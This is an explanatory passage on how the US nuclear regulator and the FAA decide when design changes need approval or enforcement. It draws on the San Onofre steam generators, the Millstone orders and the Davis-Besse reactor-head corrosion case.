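3. Does it require new technical specifications? If so, the company needs a license amendment.
4. Would it have any of eight effects listed in the rule? If so, the company needs an amendment before it makes the change.

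In plain terms, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* requires an amendment if the change would:

- make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident;
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident;
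- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material; or
- depart from the method of evaluation that supports the safety report.

If every answer is no, the company writes down its reasons and makes the change. It must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the agency may not hear of a change until long after the work is finished.

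The rule has used the phrase "more than minimal" since 1999. Before that, companies had to ask about any "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) proposed deleting that term and allowing minimal increases in risk. Companies had applied the old test inconsistently, and Millstone's long shutdown in the 1990s had drawn attention to the problem.

NRC guidance treats an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the regulatory limit, and if the resulting dose stays within any lower guideline for that accident. Suppose the calculated dose is 10 units and the limit is 25. One change may add up to 1.5 units. The next change starts from the new dose of 11.5, so it may add up to 1.35. Ten changes of the maximum size would raise the dose to almost 20 units and use up about two-thirds of the original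 margin, unless a lower guideline stopped the increases sooner. In a published letter, the NRC's advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified the 10 percent figure, and it wanted a fuller explanation of how the agency would manage incremental changes.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add another way to answer the two questions about likelihood. A company could use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change barely affects how often the core would be damaged or a large amount of radioactive material would escape early. The NRC must already have accepted the risk model in an earlier application, and the change must preserve safety margins and defense in depth. Companies could not use risk results this way to answer the other six questions. Using a risk model could make answers about likelihood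 more consistent, since two engineers may disagree about what "minimal" means but can check the same calculation, though it would also make the model's omissions more important.

Some new reactors will rely so heavily on risk analysis that the eight questions may not fit them. In June, the NRC accepted a separate risk-based test for such plants, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026). To use it, a company may have to request an exemption and propose new license conditions.

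### When the company has to ask

A license amendment begins with an application explaining the change and why the plant would remain safe. The NRC publishes a notice, invites comments and gives affected people a chance to request a hearing. It also decides whether the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration". The amendment qualifies if it would not:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated;
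- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident; or
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

This test mainly determines when a hearing takes place. The NRC judges safety in a separate review. If an amendment passes the test, the NRC can issue it after finishing that review and hold any hearing later. If it fails, the NRC must hold any requested hearing before issuing the amendment. Congress created this arrangement in 1983, after a court ruled that the NRC should have held a hearing before letting the damaged Three Mile Island plant vent radioactive gas.

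A change can easily be "more than minimal" under section 50.59 without being "significant" here. In that case, the company must ask for permission, but opponents may not get their hearing until after the change is in place.

The NRC has sped up license amendments in two ways this year. Since April 29, many routine amendments, including some on fire protection, emergency planning and security, have not needed an environmental assessment, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. A new hearing rule applies to cases announced on or after December 3. Campbell reports that it generally puts contested amendments on a 12-month schedule, with a faster track for simple ones, such as those that follow an NRC-approved template.

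### San Onofre's steam generators

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Each had two steam generators, which are tall vessels containing thousands of thin tubes. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows inside the tubes and boils clean water outside them. The tube walls must transfer heat while keeping the radioactive water out of the steam that drives the turbine.

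The old tubes were wearing out, so Edison bought four new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and installed them by early 2011. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the new tubes were made from a different alloy and held by redesigned supports. Edison obtained license amendments for related technical specifications, but concluded under section 50.59 that the new design itself did not need one.

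The eight questions show how it could reach that conclusion:

- **Likelihood.** The new alloy resisted corrosion better, and Mitsubishi's computer model predicted that the tubes would not vibrate dangerously. A rupture therefore looked less likely than before.
- **Consequences.** The safety report already covered the rupture of a tube, and the expected release of radioactive material had not grown much.
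- **New accidents or results.** A flaw that weakened many tubes at once could let several burst together, which would be worse than the single rupture in the report. Nobody had predicted such a flaw.
- **Barrier limits.** The tubes are part of a barrier, but on paper they met its limits.
- **Methods.** Edison's engineers had used different computer programs for some structural calculations. NRC inspectors later found that the company had not adequately considered whether this was a change of method that needed approval.

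On January 31, 2012, less than a year after Unit 3 had restarted with its new generators, a generator tube leaked and operators shut the reactor down. The radioactive release was tiny, but the tubes had been vibrating and rubbing against one another, and eight later failed pressure tests. Unit 2, already shut down for refueling, also had unexpected wear. Mitsubishi's model had badly underestimated how fast steam and water would flow past the tubes.

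Edison wanted to restart Unit 2 at 70 percent power. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's review of this plan amounted to a license amendment proceeding, which would give opponents a right to seek a hearing. Edison announced the following month that it would close both reactors permanently.

An earlier amendment might not have saved them. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency had missed a chance during a 2009 inspection to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation, and that NRC officials still disagreed about whether the company had needed an amendment. Reviewers might have questioned the flow model, especially for such a large component. But they would have started with Mitsubishi's wrong predictions, and the NRC does not normally repeat a supplier's whole analysis. Seven of the eight questions are about what a change would do to the plant, so someone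 who trusts a bad model can answer them honestly and still be wrong. Only the question about methods concerns the model itself, and in this case it applied to different calculations from the one that failed.

Section 50.59 may also have influenced the design. According to Mitsubishi's own investigation, engineers had considered changes to reduce the steam around the tubes. One difficulty was that these changes might have made it harder to justify the generators under section 50.59. The companies denied that they had put avoiding a review ahead of safety. Even so, a rule that exempts small changes from review gives engineers a reason to prefer a design that resembles the old one.

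The July proposal would relax the question about methods. Now, a company needs approval to replace an analytical method unless the new method gives conservative or essentially the same results, or the NRC has already approved it for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve a company's program for testing its models, and the company could then change methods within that program without further permission. The NRC would still have to approve the program for each kind of analysis.

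The NRC is right that newer models are often better and that the current rule discourages companies from adopting them. But San Onofre shows why the testing program needs to establish where a model stops being reliable, since a model can pass every comparison with older steam generators and still fail on a new arrangement of tubes. An error in the program could also spread to every later analysis that depends on it.

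### The 2015 order at Millstone

In April 2015, NRC inspectors reported that Dominion, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, had removed information from Unit 2's safety report without first obtaining the required license amendment. The information was about using one type of pump in the emergency cooling system after a hypothetical accident. Inspectors also said that Dominion had given the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information about these changes and had altered its analysis of heat in the spent fuel pool without the required amendment.

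The Day's *NRC reaches settlement with Dominion over apparent violations at Millstone* reports that the agency considered the first violation willful. Dominion disagreed, and the two sides settled later that year without resolving their disagreement. A binding order required the company to apply for approval of both matters, revise its procedures for operating and testing the pumps, and assess how it had used section 50.59. Connecticut's environment commissioner said the order also provided for evaluation by independent experts. In return, the NRC dropped further enforcement over the apparent violations.

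Removing a few lines about a pump from a safety report can matter even if the pump itself stays the same, because a company tests each later change against the report as it then stands. If the report no longer says that the plant relies on the pump, someone could later weaken the pump and honestly answer no to all eight questions.

### Changing an aircraft design

The FAA classifies design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the airplane's weight, balance, strength, reliability, handling or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. A manufacturer can approve many of these through its own FAA-authorized unit. All other changes are major and need fuller evidence. The FAA can amend the type certificate for a major change requested by the design's owner. Another company can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only the change and its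 effects on the airplane. Many airplanes have received winglets, cargo doors or internet antennas this way.

The company designing a change may know less about the airplane than its original manufacturer. In 1998, Swissair flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing 229 people. A contractor had added an entertainment system under a supplemental certificate, which a private company had issued on the FAA's behalf. The system drew power from a circuit that stayed live when pilots switched off cabin power to deal with smoke. Canadian investigators found arcing damage on one of the system's cables near where the fire probably began, but could not establish that this cable had started it. The power connection was a mistake regardless, because it defeated an emergency procedure that the original designers had provided.

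A major change also raises the question of which safety standards apply. An airplane designed in 1985 and modified in 2026 could be held to the standards of either year. The FAA's changed product rule starts from the current ones and then allows exceptions:

1. Is the change so extensive that the airplane needs a new type certificate? If so, the whole design must meet current standards.
2. If not, is the change "significant"? It usually is if it alters the airplane's general configuration or principles of construction, or undermines assumptions behind the original approval. A change that isn't significant can generally keep the older standards.
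3. Which areas does a significant change affect? Unaffected areas can keep the older standards.
4. In the affected areas, would meeting a current standard be impractical or add little to safety? If so, the manufacturer can ask to use an older one.

These exceptions keep useful improvements affordable. If fitting new engines meant recertifying the seats and doors, airlines might keep flying with the old engines. But they also encourage manufacturers to modify an old design instead of creating a new one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The FAA tries to limit this by considering earlier changes together with the latest one.

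Section 50.59 compares a nuclear plant with its own safety report and has no close equivalent to the changed product rule. A reactor can therefore go through many changes without anyone having to compare it with current standards for new plants.

### When the NRC wants a change

The backfit rule limits what the NRC may require of a plant after approving it. A backfit is a change to the plant, its procedures or its organization that the NRC imposes because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Before requiring one, the agency works through these questions:

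1. Is the change necessary to make the plant comply with its license, existing rules or the company's written commitments? If so, the NRC can require it without showing that the benefits justify the cost.
2. Is it necessary for adequate protection of the public, the minimum level of safety the law demands? If so, the NRC must require it regardless of cost.
3. If neither applies, would it substantially increase safety, and would that increase justify the cost? The NRC can require the change only if both answers are yes.

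After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, these tests led to different results for two proposed safety measures. In 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for a disaster that disabled their normal supplies. It considered this necessary for adequate protection, so it could require the equipment regardless of cost. NRC staff also recommended filtered vents at some reactors, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The calculated benefits were lower than the cost, and the staff relied partly on benefits they could not quantify. In 2015, the commissioners dropped the plan to require filtering.

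The NRC can also get the first question wrong. In 2015, its staff told Exelon that the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did not comply with requirements on how certain valves would behave in an accident, although the agency had accepted the company's analysis years earlier. Exelon appealed, and the NRC withdrew the demand in 2016 after concluding that its staff had adopted a new position and had not found a compliance failure.

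This protection is useful because companies invest billions of dollars based on an approval, and without the rule new reviewers could reopen questions that earlier reviewers had settled. Its weakness is that hazards often become clear gradually, and while the evidence is still uncertain, a cost-benefit calculation may rest on the same risk estimates that the new evidence has put in doubt.

Executive Order 14300 calls for stricter limits on changes the NRC demands once construction has begun. For reactors with certified designs, the July proposal would stop the agency from ordering a change just to make plants more alike, according to Power Magazine. It would also let companies depart more easily from some details of a certified design. The NRC could still act on a safety problem.

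### How an airworthiness directive works

The FAA doesn't have to pass a similar cost-benefit test before it issues an airworthiness directive. It needs to find that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft, engine or propeller and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A typical case goes through five steps:

1. Someone reports a problem. Manufacturers must report certain serious failures within 24 hours of determining that they occurred, and airlines report defects too.
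2. The manufacturer and the FAA investigate whether other aircraft could have the same problem and how dangerous it is.
3. The manufacturer usually develops a remedy and describes it in a service bulletin, which airlines generally don't have to follow.
4. The FAA issues a directive that makes a remedy mandatory and sets a deadline. It normally invites comments first, but it can skip this step if the danger is urgent and can send an emergency directive straight to aircraft owners and operators.
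5. Airlines comply, or get approval for another method that is safe enough. After the deadline, every flight by an airplane that does not comply is a separate violation.

The Airbus A320 case in late 2025 went through these steps unusually fast. On October 30, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to the hospital. Airbus traced the problem to a computer that helps control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the airplane, and said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software.

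On November 28, Airbus told airlines to act. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which oversees Airbus's designs, issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA followed with its own. About 6,000 airplanes were affected, more than half of the A320 family then in service. The European directive barred affected airplanes from carrying passengers after November 29 (UTC) until they had a safe computer. Airlines could make a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base.

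Airlines fixed most of the airplanes by reloading the previous version of the software, which took a few hours. Several hundred older ones were expected to need new hardware. On December 1, Airbus said fewer than 100 airplanes still needed the fix. Some space weather researchers doubted the explanation because solar activity was unremarkable on the day of the JetBlue flight, and they suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. Airlines didn't need to settle this before acting, since reverting to the earlier software removed the weakness in either case.

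The directive took effect about 30 days after the incident, and airlines finished nearly all the repairs within about two days after that. Most of the delay therefore came from working out what had happened. The airlines could act quickly because they could return to an earlier version. The incident also shows how a design change can spread a hidden fault through a fleet, since an update had introduced the weakness.

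### When a reactor's license runs out

American law limits a commercial reactor's first license to 40 years. According to the NRC, Congress chose that figure for antitrust and financial reasons, not because plants become unsafe at 40. Companies can renew for up to 20 years at a time, and the NRC's *Renewing Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* (2024) states that there is no limit on the number of renewals.

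The company may apply up to 20 years before its license expires. If it submits a sufficient application at least five years ahead, it can keep running the reactor until the NRC decides. The safety review then follows this sequence:

1. The company identifies the long-lived parts that do their job without moving or changing state, such as the reactor vessel, pipes, cables and concrete.
2. It shows how it will detect and manage the effects of aging on them.
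3. It reexamines any calculation that assumed 40 years of operation, and either shows that the result still holds or explains how it will manage the problem.
4. The NRC reviews the application and inspects the plant, while a separate team assesses the environmental effects.

The review concentrates on these parts because routine operation may not reveal their decline. A worn pump will probably fail a test, but neutron bombardment can slowly make a reactor vessel brittle while it still appears to work normally. Plants keep samples of vessel steel inside the reactor so that engineers can remove them and test them for brittleness.

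When a plant's license is renewed, its existing licensing basis carries over, with additions for aging, so an old plant doesn't have to meet every standard for a new one. The NRC argues that its everyday oversight already keeps that basis adequate. Critics reply that renewal is a natural time to check whether the plant's original assumptions about earthquakes or floods are still right. The NRC has a point that it shouldn't wait 20 years to correct an outdated flood estimate, but the backfit rule can make that difficult between renewals.

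The NRC first approved operation to 80 years in 2019, for the Turkey Point plant in Florida. In 2022, the commissioners found that the environmental study behind that approval had covered only a plant's first renewal. They restored the earlier expiration dates for Turkey Point and Peach Bottom until the agency completed the missing analysis. By May 1, 2026, the NRC had resumed approvals and granted second renewals for the two St. Lucie reactors in Florida, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials*.

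The July proposal would let a renewal last up to 40 years. It would also remove the limit on how early a company may apply and let applicants propose risk-based ways of managing aging. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that most American reactors are already operating beyond 40 years under approved programs for managing aging. If the proposal becomes final, a single review could in principle extend a plant's license from 60 years to 100. The applicant would still have to deal with aging beyond the period that current guidance covers, but nobody has run a large commercial reactor for that long. A scheduled review after 20 years would probably be worth its cost for such a plant.

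In July, the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to take up the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, after the executive order's November deadline.

### Asking too often and too seldom

Requiring permission for too many changes costs money and can reduce safety. A company may keep an outdated analysis or postpone a useful repair because the paperwork takes a year. Unnecessary requests also occupy reviewers who could be looking at something more dangerous. The NRC says some requests during the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 may not have been important to safety. It estimates that the July proposal as a whole would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting. The White House's budget plan for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 NRC jobs, according to FedScoop, which could make reviewers' time even scarcer.

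Asking the NRC for approval too seldom can cost much more, though. A 2014 settlement over San Onofre divided about $4.7 billion in costs between the plant's owners and their customers. If a full review costs $1 million, that would pay for 4,700 reviews. Even a one-in-ten chance of catching such a flaw would be worth the cost of 470 reviews. The review cost and the odds are invented, but the comparison suggests that the NRC should look closely at a few large changes and leave most small ones to the company.

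Section 50.59 only partly works this way. It sorts changes by their predicted effects, so a steam generator replacement can avoid review if the predictions are favorable, while a small change can require an amendment because it affects a technical specification. The company making the predictions also saves time and money if it concludes that no amendment is needed. NRC inspectors check a sample of these evaluations, but at San Onofre they reviewed the evaluation and missed its weaknesses.

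The NRC could keep the eight questions and also require a company to give notice before it replaces a major component or the method used to analyze one. The company would not have to wait for approval if its answers were sound, but inspectors could examine those answers before the new equipment was running, instead of reading a summary up to two years later.

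## Acting against a whole organization: Millstone and Davis-Besse

Controls on changes work only if the company obeys them. Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut, repeatedly changed its reactors without properly checking the effects. In 1996 the NRC barred all three Millstone reactors from restarting until the company showed it could comply with its licenses. A few years later, the agency used the same power at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid. In both cases the trouble came from how the company ran the plant, so no single repair would have been enough.

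### The NRC's enforcement steps

The NRC can respond to violations with increasing force:

1. It issues a notice of violation, and the company must normally explain the cause and the correction in writing.
2. It imposes a fine. In 2004 the maximum was $120,000 per violation per day, and it has since risen with inflation.
3. It issues an order that changes the license or requires a particular action.
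4. It orders the company to hire an outside organization, which the NRC must approve, to check the company's work.
5. It keeps the plant shut until it agrees that the company is ready to restart.
6. It revokes the license.
7. It refers the case to the Justice Department, which can prosecute.

The steps don't have to come in this order. For example, prosecutors may finish long after a plant has restarted. Fines have also become less common for ordinary safety violations. Since 2000, the NRC has mostly responded to those with its color ratings and extra inspections, and has reserved fines for violations that are willful, obstruct its oversight or cause actual harm.

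The NRC rarely orders a running plant to shut down. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) counted one such order in the NRC's first 28 years, at Peach Bottom in 1987. The owners of Millstone and Davis-Besse shut their reactors down themselves, and the NRC then refused to let them restart without its approval. This is much easier for a regulator than ordering a shutdown, because the NRC has to justify stopping a running reactor, but once the reactor is down, the company has to show that it is fit to run.

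### Millstone's spent fuel and its employees

Used reactor fuel stays hot for years, so workers move it into a pool of cooled water. The safety report for Millstone Unit 1 assumed that a normal refueling would put about a third of the core in the pool. The company routinely moved the whole core, sometimes before the required cooling time had passed. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed the practice in 1992 and worried that the pool's cooling system could not remove enough heat if part of it failed. He pressed his managers without success and eventually went to the NRC. In August 1995, he and a campaign group petitioned the agency to act.

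Moving a whole core can be safe, and other plants did it with the right analysis. But the practice showed that Unit 1 did not match its safety report, and the company's own review soon suggested that Units 2 and 3 might have similar discrepancies. Callan's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998), a memo from the NRC's top staff official to its commissioners, describes the shutdowns. Unit 1 had shut down for refueling in November 1995. The company stopped Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris might have clogged valves in its emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because valves that should seal the containment building did not meet NRC requirements.

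Many other employees had complained to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year from people at Millstone over about ten years. This suggested that they had little faith in the company's own procedure. Company studies going back to 1991 had found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. The NRC had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against such employees, but little had changed.

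At the time, the NRC kept a watch list of troubled plants and reviewed it twice a year. A Category 2 plant could run but received extra attention. A Category 3 plant had to stay shut until the company showed substantial improvement and the commissioners authorized a restart. Millstone entered Category 2 in January 1996. On June 28, the NRC (1996) announced that the commissioners had moved all three units to Category 3, three days after the agency's staff had again listed them in Category 2. The reactors were already shut down, so in practice the move took the restart decision away from the company. The color ratings replaced the watch list in 2000.

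### Independent checks on the corrections

On August 14, 1996, the NRC ordered the company to pay for independent verification of its corrections. The company had already promised to compare each unit with its design and license and to fix the differences, but it had a long record of finding problems and not correcting them. Callan's *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (1998) explains how the verification worked at Unit 3:

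1. The company reviewed all 88 of the unit's most important systems.
2. It chose an engineering firm, Sargent & Lundy, to check the results. The NRC interviewed the firm's staff and approved both the firm and its audit plan.
3. Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of the 88 systems in detail. The NRC controlled the selection and let a Connecticut advisory council pick some of them, so the company could not steer the reviewers toward its best work.
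4. The firm also checked the critical features of 22 systems needed in an accident, and about 300 past changes to procedures, drawings and settings.
5. It published each discrepancy on a website two days after issuing it. The company had to respond, and NRC inspectors checked the corrections.

Sargent & Lundy spent about 160,000 hours on its review, about what 80 engineers work in a year, and the NRC spent 12,000 hours on inspections. By late May 1998, the firm had found nothing that would have stopped a safety system from working, but it had found 18 lesser departures from the design or license and 580 minor errors.

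Finding no serious faults in 15 systems does not show that the other 73 had none. If nine of the 88 had still contained a serious fault and the firm had picked its 15 at random, it would have had about a one in six chance of missing all nine. The broader checks on accident equipment reduced that risk, and the NRC accepted that more small errors probably remained.

### Independent oversight of employee concerns

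The second order came on October 24. NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) gave the company 60 days to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire a second outside organization to oversee the plan.

That organization could not include anyone who had been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. Its staff had free access to the site and reported their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften them before the regulator saw them. An employee who did not want to approach either the company or the NRC could take a concern to the outside organization, which had to pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name.

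The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. The consultants judged the site against 12 signs of a strong safety culture and, that April, found the company's performance acceptable for a restart. The NRC agreed after its own inspections, although it relied a good deal on the consultants' work. Some old attitudes may have survived. In May, the commissioners asked their staff to look into a company document in which managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics".

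### What became of the three units

To restart a unit, the company had to satisfy both orders and pass an NRC review of its system for correcting faults, its quality-assurance staff, its backlog of postponed work and how the operators ran the plant. The commissioners approved Unit 3's restart in June 1998, and the unit started up on June 30.

The company decided that Unit 1 was not worth the expense and told the NRC in July 1998 that the unit would close permanently. The agency dropped the verification requirement there. At Unit 2, another firm, Parsons, found 75 lesser departures from the design or license, compared with 22 in the final count at Unit 3. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (1999), by Callan's successor, Travers, attributes part of the difference to the older unit's vaguer records and to company reviews that were unfinished when Parsons began. Unit 2 restarted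 in May 1999, two months after the NRC closed the employee-concerns order.

The people in charge had changed too. Bruce Kenyon, who took over the company's nuclear business in 1996, borrowed management teams from three other utilities, one for each unit. He told Nuclear Engineering International that Millstone's resources had been in line with the rest of the industry and that ineffective leadership had caused the decline. If he was right, a larger budget alone would not have helped.

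### Millstone's fines and guilty pleas

In December 1997, the NRC proposed fines totaling $2.1 million, its largest penalty yet, and the company agreed to pay. Nearly half was for failing to correct known problems. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) described many of the violations as signs of "a deficient safety culture" and said that the fines might have been higher if the units had not already been shut for so long. The company spent more than $500 million, over 200 times the fine, bringing Units 2 and 3 back into line with their designs and licenses.

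Criminal convictions came last, in September 1999, when two Northeast Utilities subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felony counts and agreed to pay $10 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Six of the counts were for water pollution. The company also admitted faking the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operator licenses, Providence Business News reported in *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

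The false statements weakened both the organization and person layers of licensing, but six of the seven candidates at Unit 1 failed the NRC's examination, which revealed what the paperwork had hidden. After the pleas, the NRC noted that its inspectors can check only a sample of a plant's work and records, so it depends on companies to give it complete and accurate information.

### How acid ate through the reactor head at Davis-Besse

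The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and flashes to steam, it leaves dry crystals that do little damage, but acid that stays wet can corrode carbon steel by inches a year.

The reactor's head, an 80-ton lid bolted to the top, was made of carbon steel more than six inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it. One of them cracked and let water seep onto the head. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated this leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the one gallon a minute that the NRC allowed from unidentified sources.

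In March 2002, with the plant shut for refueling, workers repairing the nozzle saw it tip sideways because the steel that should have held it was gone. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from September 2002, describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went down to the lining. The lining, which was about three-sixteenths of an inch thick and not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted unless the backup systems worked. In 2004, the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

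### Why inspectors missed it

The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, although it left many traces. Boric acid coated the containment building's air coolers. These had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid also clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters collected rust. FirstEnergy made the cleaning part of routine maintenance.

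NRC inspectors knew about these signs but had not learned what they could mean together. They also thought they knew the source, a leaking valve that explained much of the lost water. After the company repaired the valve in 1999, the leak rate stayed at least twice as high as its old level, but nobody pursued it because it was still far below the limit. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them and told GAO that he would not have thought them important at the time.

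The company's own inspections were weak because a structure above the head left only small openings for viewing it. FirstEnergy had put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. In 2000, it restarted the plant without removing all the acid from the head, although it had recorded the cleaning as complete.

The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and every color rating since the system began in 2000 had been green, so the regional office gave its attention to other plants. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the company and the industry for not learning from earlier leaks, the company for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for not putting together what it already knew. Agency managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

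### The shutdown order the NRC didn't issue

In spring 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks running around several of its nozzles. That August, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut down Davis-Besse by the end of December. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown under the rule against leaks, and nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running. The staff instead based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition.

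At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

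The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The staff were using guidance written for license amendments, under which the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to that risk. The estimate was over five times that limit, and it still understated the plant's risk because it left out corrosion of the head.

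NRC officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that the agency had accepted higher risks elsewhere. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO could not settle the matter from the agency's files because officials had not recorded how they decided.

GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant, but the NRC said its existing guidance was enough. GAO had the better argument, since NRC staff had used rules meant for another purpose and left too little evidence to show whether they had followed them. Still, the seven-week delay was a small part of the failure, because an order effective at the end of December would have exposed the cavity only slightly sooner, after years of missed signs.

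### Two years shut, and safety culture as a condition

A special NRC panel oversaw the recovery and held public meetings near the plant. Its checklist required FirstEnergy to replace the head, repair the programs that should have caught the corrosion, and show that its people were ready to run the reactor. The company also replaced the plant's management.

The panel made safety culture part of the test. Safety culture means the attitudes and habits that lead an organization to give safety problems the attention they deserve. A consulting firm visited in February 2003, surveyed the staff, interviewed 88 people and watched others work. It looked for five characteristics, such as clear accountability for safety and a habit of learning from mistakes. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) reported that none was yet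 clearly evident, even though the plant had been shut for a year and was under close scrutiny. That November, about 17 percent of workers in a company survey still believed managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems.

The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that FirstEnergy commission an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years. This condition is difficult to enforce because a culture assessment, unlike a test of a new reactor head, has no clear pass or fail result. It rests largely on what employees say, and they may give more favorable answers when their jobs depend on a restart, so it was sensible to repeat the assessments afterward.

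The NRC was also inconsistent about safety culture. In 1998, while Millstone was recovering under an order about its working environment, the commissioners decided to judge a company's management only through the plant's performance. In 2004, the agency told GAO that looking more directly for early signs of decline would come too close to managing the plants. It would judge a company's culture before a restart but not while the plant was running, when a warning would have been more useful. It later added safety culture to its routine oversight.

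The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, a record at the time, and the company paid $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

### Punishing individuals

The NRC also acted against people who had worked on FirstEnergy's 2001 assurances. In 2005 it barred Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, from NRC-licensed work for five years, and in January 2006 it did the same to David Geisen, a manager of design engineering. Federal juries later convicted both men of concealing information from the NRC or making false statements to it, and judges sentenced them to probation and fines. A jury acquitted a contractor who stood trial with Geisen.

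Geisen challenged his ban before an NRC licensing board. In 2009, the board overturned it because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false, and the commissioners upheld that decision the next year. By then he had been out of the industry for more than three years. The conviction stood, so a court and the NRC's judges reached different conclusions about much the same events.

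There is a good argument for personal sanctions. The NRC has to rely on what companies tell it, and an engineer who could lose their career has a reason to refuse to sign a misleading letter. A fine on the company may not provide that reason, because shareholders pay it. Bans also apply to people who hold no license for the NRC to revoke.

At Davis-Besse, though, the sanctions probably added little to safety. They came years after FirstEnergy had replaced its managers and the reactor head, and they punished people below the executives who had set the budgets and schedules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the company had scapegoated Siemaszko, who had pressed for a thorough cleaning of the head. Punishing engineers may also make others less frank, as in the SabreTech case. A personal ban is most useful when the regulator can prove a deliberate lie and act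 on it quickly.

### Why the NRC acted late, and whether the plants improved

At Millstone, employees had warned the NRC openly for years. The agency investigated many of their complaints, confirmed some and issued fines, but it treated them mostly as separate violations until the spent-fuel case drew public attention. At Davis-Besse, the warnings were physical traces that meant little individually, and word of them did not reach the specialists who might have understood them. Good ratings protected Davis-Besse from scrutiny, while Millstone kept running despite a visibly bad record. The NRC therefore needed both a way to recognize a pattern and the willingness to act on it.

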